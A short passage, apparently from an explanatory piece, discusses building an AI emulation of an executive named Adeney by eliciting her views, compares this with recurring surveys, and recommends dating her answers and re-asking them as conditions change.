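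The comparison favours elicitation, because a recurring survey asks much the same questions each time, whereas colleagues will ask Adeney's emulation about matters her interviewer only touched on. The paper also warns that the simulations would probably get worse if the executives stopped answering. Business conditions change every quarter, and views on AI policy can change about as fast, so a developer should date each of Adeney's answers and ask her again when events make an answer out of date.
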